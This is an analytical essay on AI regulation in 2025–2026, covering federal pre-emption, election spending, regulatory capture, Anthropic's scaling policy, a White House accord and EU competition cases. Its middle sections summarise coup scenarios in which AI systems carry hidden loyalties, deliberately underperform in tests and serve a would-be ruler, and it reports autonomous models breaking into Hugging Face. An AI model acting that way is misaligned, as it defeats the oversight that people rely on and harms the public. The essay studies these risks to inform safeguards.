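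The first pre-emption proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and put very little in place of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports two failed attempts to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills, followed by plans to add it to a package on children's online safety.

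Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. His administration followed in March 2026 with a proposal for Congress. It would bar states from regulating AI development but still let them enforce general laws against fraud and protect children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

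Legal pressure may have had some effect without any new statute. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Proposals in Congress became stricter on AI companies. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)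 reports that these duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the November elections, Trahan rewrote that clause as "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet signed on to the changes.

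The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, shows how lobbying can fail. It claimed that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Seventeen months after the Senate vote, there was still no federal statute overriding state laws.

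But the advocates of regulation had no federal statute either. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, and Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 seats in the new Senate. An industry has to persuade far fewer people to block a law than to pass one.

### What the companies' money bought in 2026

AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which favours stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

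NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports what the two networks spent and how their candidates did:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, and some had hardly any record on AI.

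Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Other politicians could conclude that regulating AI is bad for their careers. But his defeat also mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

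The money mattered less in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

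Voters in this election paid attention to data centres and to AI's effect on society, and candidates responded, so Stigler's description of an inattentive public largely did not fit. Voters are much less likely to follow how a bill defines "developer" or where it sets a threshold, so companies may keep their advantage on those details even when they lose the public argument.

The AI industry was also divided in the elections. Anthropic paid to support candidates who wanted stricter rules, while investors in the same technology paid to support their opponents. Anthropic's money gave supporters of regulation far more than a scattered public could have raised, but it also made them depend on a frontier developer that has its own views about which rules to adopt.

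### Do rules protect the largest companies?

Another criticism is that strict regulation suits the biggest companies because they can afford it. Many compliance costs are fixed. A $2 million annual audit would take 10% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 million a year, but only 0.004% at one that brings in $50 billion. The larger company might welcome the rule if it drives out competitors.

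Regulation has favored larger, established companies in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), which discusses an assessment by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two American examples. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman argues that even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can reduce competition.

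*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measures how Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, changed more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as those that place advertisements. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both effects had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

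Concentration rose there because customers chose to keep the best-known suppliers. Something similar could happen under SB 813. If banks and hospitals insisted on audited AI models, developers would in practice need the voluntary audit to sell to them.

A legislature can avoid much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small companies. The June draft in Congress put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up below the relevant threshold pays nothing, and a company above it pays little compared with what it spends on training. For example, a $2 million audit adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

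Companies can also lobby over where thresholds are set. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A high threshold protects newcomers, but it can let a powerful developer escape the rules. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded company that trained a frontier model but sold nothing.

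Leading AI labs called for regulation in September 2026, which revived the suspicion that they wanted rules to protect themselves. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study had described how a large company could do this by asking the government to turn its existing practices into law, which costs it little and forces competitors to spend money catching up. *Law Proofing the Future* warns more broadly that a public anxious about AI may demand rules that lead to regulatory capture.

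Support from the labs is still poor evidence that a rule is bad. A company that would lose business by taking precautions alone may want its rivals to take them too, and the public could also benefit. In the 2026 elections, AI money backed both strict and light regulation, so rejecting every policy with industry support would have meant rejecting both.

The details of what a company asks for are more revealing. Stigler's theory gives more reason to suspect a licence that incumbents help to award than a duty that falls only on the largest developers. A request for "national" rules is ambiguous, since a company might want them to add to state laws or to replace them. A company's position on Trahan's floor would show which it wanted, because a company that mainly wanted to escape California's rules would gain little from the floor.

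### Making capture harder

If capture is a matter of degree, the design of an institution can reduce it. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, funding research independent of companies, and limiting the jobs officials can take after they leave office. They also want the public and advocacy groups involved before a bill exists, because the first draft determines much of what follows.

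Some of this has reached legislation. The June draft would have given CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, $300 million over three years, making it less dependent on developers' accounts of their systems. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from taking clients when a financial or business interest could impair their judgement. It also bars them from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the matter being audited.

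Such provisions leave companies some ways to influence regulation. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays still has a reason to keep the developer happy. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure of lobbying would be enough, and many thought little could be done about the influence of shared backgrounds and admiration for successful founders.

A stronger regulator may also draw pressure from groups other than AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, and that these groups could press a central AI regulator for protection. Stigler, who would have expected this, thought it useless to preach to regulators who served an industry and said they would change only when their political support changed.

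## Would rules still hold against a group with far better AI than everyone else?

Companies that lobby against a law usually obey it if it passes. A court can fine them if they don't, and if they refuse to pay, officials can seize the money. Rules would be much weaker if a company or a politician could ignore the court, and a group with far better AI than everyone else might be able to do so.

### What makes a rule bind

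A rule restrains someone only if somebody sees the breach, somebody with authority acts on it, and people carry out the order. Suppose a law forbids the head of an AI company from keeping a private version of its best model without safety restrictions. An employee or auditor has to discover the private version, and a regulator or judge has to order the company to delete it. Engineers then have to delete it, or police have to enter the building and make them.

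The rule fails if any one of the three links fails. If each link holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rule works about 86% of the time. At 70% each, it works about a third of the time. Much better AI could weaken all three links at once.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and that can do physical work through robots. Forethought estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. The report identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

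A loyal AI workforce would weaken the last check, the people who carry out orders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse. An AI system that replaces them will refuse only if its developers trained it to, and the developers may have ordinary reasons not to. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. In another, an army buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

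Better training would not easily solve this, because leaders have legitimate authority and an AI system has to accept most of their orders. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

Hidden loyalties would make a breach harder to see. An AI system with a hidden loyalty seems to serve the institution that uses it but secretly works for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. Forethought also says that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. That protection would disappear if AI did the work. A chief executive could tell a loyal AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next model, which could then pass it on to its successors, including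 those that run military equipment.

Auditors might miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI was weaker, or because the company didn't let them examine the model's internal workings and training data. But detection methods will improve too, and Forethought accepts that hidden loyalties may be no harder to find than to insert.

A group with the only copy of a very capable system could interfere with every stage of enforcement. It could use the system to find legal loopholes, influence the politicians who would have to act, or hack investigators' computers. A model with a hidden loyalty could also deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

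Caution could lead to such access. A company that has built a dangerous hacking system has good reason to keep it from the public, and then from most of its own staff. The chief executive may still demand unmonitored access, arguing that it saves time. If AI also takes over the company's research, few other people will need the best models for their work.

### A company head and a head of state

One of Forethought's scenarios begins with a company that fully automates AI research and then makes years of technological advances in months. It replaces its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break the company up. The chief executive then orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head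 of state.

The company may have broken no rule before the government intervened, since it is legal to grow quickly, automate jobs and build factories. The government sees the danger and has the authority to act, but it can't enforce its order. The company has no employees left who might obey a court rather than their employer, and the police and army can't overpower the drones. The order was also a structural measure, and breaking the company up a few years earlier might have worked, but by this point a breakup is no easier to enforce than a fine.

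The robots are the most doubtful part of this scenario. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Until then, anyone building a private army needs many human workers, who take time to recruit and could reveal the plan.

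A head of state would start with more legal authority and wouldn't need an army of robots. In the executive coup scenario, he cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new government agency, and gains sole access to its best systems. These systems help his party win landslides with carefully targeted messages. He watches the population, prosecutes opponents selectively, and secretly launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure. He blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

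The cyberattack is a crime, but investigators would have to trace it to him, and he has better AI than they do. Prosecutors who learned the truth would probably work for the government he runs. Several of the other steps could be lawful or close to it. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use all of them, so rules written for a short-staffed government would restrain him less than their drafters expected. The first step is also plausible. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, a US congressional commission had already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

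Both stories are illustrations, and Forethought gives no probability for either. Each plot, like a rule, is less likely to succeed the more steps have to go right. Six independent steps with a 60% chance each would all succeed about 5% of the time. The overall chance of a coup could be higher, because someone who failed on one path could try another.

### Safeguards that can be withdrawn

A powerful group might be able to get rid of a rule instead of defying it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises this problem for plans to combine the West's leading developers in one project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The project's designers could limit its political lobbying, or let many companies compete to sell access to its models. But Forethought argues that such checks would be "a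 matter of policy, not competitive survival", which makes them easier to reverse.

By contrast, a developer with rivals can lose customers if it raises prices or holds back its better models, and its managers can't vote to abolish that pressure. Its rivals also employ people with the skill to discover misconduct and a reason to publicise it. With only one project, the world would have to rely on that project's willingness to keep its own checks. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is very uncertain whether a single project would be worse overall. The argument about withdrawal doesn't depend on the answer, and events in 2026 offer two tests of that argument.

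### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with weaker, conditional ones.

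Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

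The new policy still provides for delay in two situations. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until it matches their protection. In practice, "highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

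Anthropic's process for changing its policy supports the claim that such policies are easy to withdraw. The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. No outsider can veto a change, although the company promises to publish each one. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three further versions.

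However, the case also weakens the argument for relying on rivals instead, because Anthropic gave the existence of rivals as its reason for dropping the pledge. Competition can stop a company from overcharging its customers and still push it to take risks it would rather avoid. A law that made every developer pause under the same conditions would have removed Anthropic's stated reason. The policy itself recommends a similar system, in which third parties, probably national regulators, would judge whether each frontier developer's safety case is good enough.

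Anthropic's promise to delay when clearly ahead applies when outsiders would have most to fear from the company. But Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and its board could change the promise. The policy gives employees some ways to check on their leaders. Staff with regular clearance can read the full risk reports, and anyone who suspects a breach can report it anonymously. These measures help outsiders only while the company still employs enough people who understand what its models are doing.

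Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers put controls on insiders "up to and including the company’s CEO". Such controls would directly limit exclusive access. But this is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plans do include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

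### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls on its models, appoints an internal team to check that they work, hires an outside auditor or evaluator to check again, and makes an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

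When a reporter asked whether the deal was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The deal is not legally enforceable, and it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Musk said the executives had agreed to grade each other's homework, which he thought was much better than grading their own (The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026)).

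The accord's second link is weak even without superhuman AI. An auditor may well find a breach, but reports it to a committee of the company's own board. If the board does nothing, the accord gives nobody else the power to act. The four layers, as Business Standard describes them, also concern whether models behave as the company intends, for example by not hacking into other systems. None of them limits what a chief executive may do with a model that behaves as intended.

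In December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company was to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

Voluntary rules can still affect what companies do. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI announced it was cancelling the release of its latest model because its own tests had shown the model did not meet safety standards. Voluntary rules can also turn into law. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and the accord leaves open putting its four steps into law. But laws can omit voluntary commitments, as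 SB 53 omits Anthropic's old promise to pause.

Neither case is strong evidence of how durable enforceable law would be, because both involved promises that companies made about themselves. A company's board can't repeal a law such as SB 53. Alex Pascal, a critic of the accord who directs a centre for the study of the internet and society, told AP that reducing the harms of AI would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

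### Rules can work before anyone tries to break them

Forethought recommends many rules, even though it acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove some of them on the way to seizing power.

Its first reason for optimism is that some safeguards need more than one party's consent to remove. A government that buys AI under a contract restricting its use can't rewrite the contract alone. A chief executive who wants to stop sharing information about the company's models will upset others who rely on that information, and together they may be strong enough to resist. Safeguards that place little burden on work also last longer than burdensome ones, because nobody can credibly claim that they must be removed for the sake of productivity.

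A restriction set by an AI supplier works better against a company head than against a head of state. A president who dislikes the supplier's terms can look for another supplier, threaten the first one or ask the legislature for new powers. The restriction would be harder for a president to get around if several companies had the capability and all imposed the same restriction.

Forethought also argues that many people who would seize power if it were within reach would never set out to get it. A chief executive with sole, unmonitored access to the best AI in the world might be tempted. If the company starts requiring two people to approve such access years before the AI is dangerous, the temptation may never arise. The rule then has to hold against an ordinary executive while employees, courts and police can still do their work, rather than against a determined plotter with superhuman AI.

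This is the best reply to the argument from superior AI, because it aims to prevent a final confrontation, in which rules might fail. But it depends on how many potential captors are opportunists rather than planners, and Forethought offers no evidence on that. It also requires people to adopt the rules early. Forethought hopes they will, since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, and even powerful people have reason to fear that it will be someone else. The heads of today's leading companies, however, may already have a good idea of their chances.

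### The lead the argument assumes

All three risk factors require much more capable AI than existed in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Part of that gap has since closed. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that break-in is far from disabling an army, and it was an accident that other people discovered rather than a leader's secret plan.

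The large lead hasn't appeared either. Forethought expected the number of frontier projects to shrink as costs rose. It argued that there were already few, since only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped one difficult test. On Epoch AI's broader index, seven companies were still close together in May 2026. The two measures differ, but they aren't evidence that the field has narrowed. A group with a four-month lead over several competitors can't count on being the only one with superior AI.

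Forethought argues that the danger is serious even with several similar companies, though much greater with one. A lead of a few months could also matter more once AI does most AI research. Because the argument is conditional, it doesn't show that today's rules can't restrain today's companies, but it does support putting safeguards in place while enforcement still works.

### Could a structure be undone as well?

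A rival can't be repealed like a law, but a leading group may still find ways to get rid of it. Forethought lists ways a front-runner could extend its lead, such as buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects. It could also buy a competitor or agree with one not to compete. Governments use merger control and cartel laws to prevent such purchases and agreements. Competition as a safeguard therefore depends partly on rules, which need the same three links as any others.

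A head of state can act more directly by bringing all frontier AI development into one agency, which removes every rival in the country at once. Forethought's executive coup scenario begins this way. If the law keeps AI companies separate, a new law can merge them. The table shows who can end several kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| A company's own policy, such as Anthropic's pledge | The company's board |
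| The White House accord | Any signatory, without legal penalty |
| A state law on conduct, such as SB 53 | The state's legislature and governor, or Congress by overriding it |
| A federal law that keeps companies separate | Congress and the president |
| A rival developer | A buyer, if merger law allows it, or a government that takes it over |

Laws on conduct and laws on ownership are about equally easy to repeal. Whether the restrained party can act alone matters more. A company head usually can't end any of the last three safeguards without help, but a president whose party controls the legislature may be able to end them all.

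Structures take more work to undo than conduct rules. An official can quietly stop enforcing a rule in an afternoon. Merging several companies means moving staff, computers and contracts while owners, employees and foreign customers object, which gives courts and voters time to respond. In a war or another emergency, those objections might not last long.

Rivals can also help with the three links. A rival with equally good AI can discover a hidden loyalty that a government auditor would miss, and an army that buys from several developers is less likely to end up with systems that all obey the same person. But a rival can't arrest anyone, and if it warns a court, the court still needs people who will carry out its orders.

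Publishing model weights is the hardest structural alternative to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy. But published models become outdated. If a head of state took over all the frontier developers, the public would still have the models it had already downloaded, and those would protect people less each time those developers trained a better one.

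## What can rules on conduct do against concentrated power?

Legislators have often left a monopoly in place and regulated what its owner may do with it, an approach that has some advantages for AI. If one large producer can operate more cheaply than two, requiring it to serve everyone preserves that saving. Officials can also loosen a mistaken rule more easily than they can reassemble a company they have broken up.

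Four kinds of rule are relevant. Laws can require companies to serve their rivals on equal terms, report mergers in advance, or open their work to outside inspection, and they can limit what officials and military commanders may do with AI.

### Equal terms on railways and telephone lines

An equal-terms duty requires the owner of a network to offer everyone the same price and service. A ban on cloud providers favouring their own models is one example. An interoperability duty requires a company to let other companies' products work with its own. A phone maker, for example, might have to give every AI assistant the same access to the calendar as its own assistant.

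In the 19th century, American railroads gave large customers such as Standard Oil secret discounts that smaller rivals could not get. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 outlawed this discrimination and created a commission to enforce the ban, but the commission could do little for almost twenty years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates, and the railroads won 15 of the 16 cases that reached the Court by 1905. Congress responded with the Elkins Act of 1903, which punished customers who took secret discounts as well as the railroads that gave them, and the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission set maximum rates.

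The commission later became a standard example of regulatory capture. Congress put trucking under its control in 1935, and for decades the commission kept many new firms out of the market, which protected the railroads and established truckers.

Courts can back a duty to deal on equal terms with the threat of a breakup. A group of railroads controlled the rail crossings of the Mississippi at St Louis, so every other line had to deal with it. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railroads on reasonable terms or be dissolved.

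The telephone network is a more encouraging example, though change came slowly. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, used to forbid customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the phone line. AT&T then allowed outside equipment but made customers rent a protective connecting device from it. The commission eventually replaced that requirement with a technical standard that any manufacturer could meet. Answering machines, fax machines and modems from many companies followed, about a decade after the Carterfone decision.

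After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, local phone companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to about half by the mid-1990s. The equal-access rule was not the only cause of this drop, since the local companies no longer belonged to AT&T and had less reason to favour it.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

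Meta's handling of WhatsApp repeated the Carterfone story within a year. Meta owns WhatsApp and added its own AI assistant, Meta AI, to the app in Europe in March 2025. Rival assistants reached WhatsApp users through an interface that Meta had built for businesses. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that would exclude all of these rivals by 15 January 2026.

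Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in November it widened the case to cover the new terms. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025), ten weeks after Meta introduced them and three weeks before they took full effect.

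Meta let rival chatbots stay on WhatsApp in Italy, but from 16 February 2026 it charged their developers about $0.0691 for each AI-generated reply, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*.

The European Commission had opened its own case in December, and elsewhere in the EU the ban took effect on schedule. In March Meta offered to readmit rivals across Europe for between €0.049 and €0.1323 a message, depending on the country (El Output, *WhatsApp opens the door to rival AI chatbots in Europe*). Someone who gets ten replies a day receives about 300 a month, so one such user would cost the chatbot's developer between €15 and €40 a month, which few developers could afford for people who use their chatbot for free.

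The Commission concluded that the fee amounted to another ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the order would last until the end of the investigation or June 2029, whichever came first. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe on 13 July, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports.

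This was very fast for competition law. Kirkwood cites a study which found that EU investigations of this kind last almost four years on average. The Commission opened a case about Google's shopping service in 2010 and decided it in 2017, and the last appeal ended in 2024. Against Meta, the Commission relied on a rarely used power to issue temporary orders where delay could do irreparable harm, and its order came eight months after the new terms.

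It was less impressive by the standards of AI, because ChatGPT was missing from WhatsApp in most of Europe for six months, about as long as a leading developer's advantage over its followers lasts. The Italian authority had acted faster than the Commission but, according to Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026), it lost jurisdiction over the same conduct when the Commission extended its case to Italy on 15 April. Italy then closed its case without deciding whether Meta had broken the law.

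Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI is a large, established company. But smaller companies brought the case to the Commission, including the maker of the assistant Poke (Clubic, *ChatGPT est de retour sur WhatsApp, et son accès est complètement gratuit*, 2026). Meta also argued that chatbots did not need WhatsApp, that they strained its systems and that offering access for a fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

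The case was unusually easy to remedy. Meta had offered free access before, so the Commission could order it to restore its old terms without having to work out a fair price. The law also favored the Commission because Meta had withdrawn access it once gave. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that when a company has never given access, regulators can generally find an abuse only if competitors cannot do without that access.

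That limit is serious for AI capability, because a developer that has always kept its best model to itself has not withdrawn access from anyone. An outsider who wanted access would have to show that the model was indispensable, and the developer could point to rival models only a few months behind. The outsider's argument would be much stronger once no rival was close, but by then the developer would also be much more powerful.

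### Rules written in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that competition rules written in advance work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. They would borrow such rules from the law on railways, telephones and other utilities, including duties not to discriminate and to let rivals connect. The long delays in European antitrust cases support their argument.

The EU already has such a law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022. It imposes duties on the largest online platforms, such as not favouring their own services in rankings. The services it covers include messaging apps, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but it was written before ChatGPT appeared and does not list AI models as a separate category. The European Commission has tried to apply it to AI through the existing categories. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and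 Microsoft's cloud services should come under the DMA. In January 2026 it started to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as Google's own AI services have.

Yet the Commission brought the WhatsApp case under ordinary antitrust law, as The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) notes. Rules written in advance save time only when their drafters foresaw the conduct. Companies can also contest whether the rules apply to them. The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026) reports that an EU court removed Facebook Marketplace from the DMA's scope in June.

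Merger notification is an older example of a rule that applies in advance. Since 1976, American law has required companies to tell the government about large mergers and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. Authorities used to sue after the merger, when the company had already combined its staff and equipment and a judge would have had to separate them. Notification lets authorities object before the companies combine.

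A company can avoid notification by hiring another company's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The British authority decided that this was a merger and cleared it. The European Commission also regarded it as a merger but could not review it after member states withdrew their requests for a review. A broader definition of a merger could close that gap, but no definition would cover a developer that pulls ahead because its own AI does its research.

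### Making a company's work visible

Disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers help outsiders discover a breach. They could also give early warning that a developer is gaining a dangerous lead. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, who is using them and with how much compute. This would include models used only internally. Where publishing this information would be unsafe, developers would instead give it to auditors, several officials and legislators from every major party.

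California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides a small part of this. Large frontier developers must publish safety plans and normally report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers even models that nobody outside the company can use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

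But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage involving things like biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape control. A chief executive could quietly reserve an obedient model for his own use without creating such a risk. The law's whistleblower protection is also aimed at employees who work on serious safety risks, who may not include the engineer who gives the chief executive his private access.

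The EU's AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission used its investigative powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legal requests for information. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

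The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting, cites unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal investigations for December or January. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

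Those incidents exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models on the market. An official told journalists that the European Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even on that reading, the Act might not cover a model that stays inside the company and does exactly what its owner wants, although outsiders most need an inspector when a company has exclusive access.

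| Law | Position in late 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU antitrust law | Temporary WhatsApp order in effect, investigation continuing | Market concentration |
| Digital Markets Act | In force for designated platforms | Market concentration |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Commission has sent its first requests for information | Safety, transparency and copyright |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety |
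| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety |

None of the five bans one person from having sole control of the most capable model. The safety laws might still expose a growing concentration of capability, because a developer that reports on a model's dangers also reveals something about its abilities. The competition laws could stop a company from using its control of a platform or cloud to shut out rivals.

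### Would a fine deter anyone?

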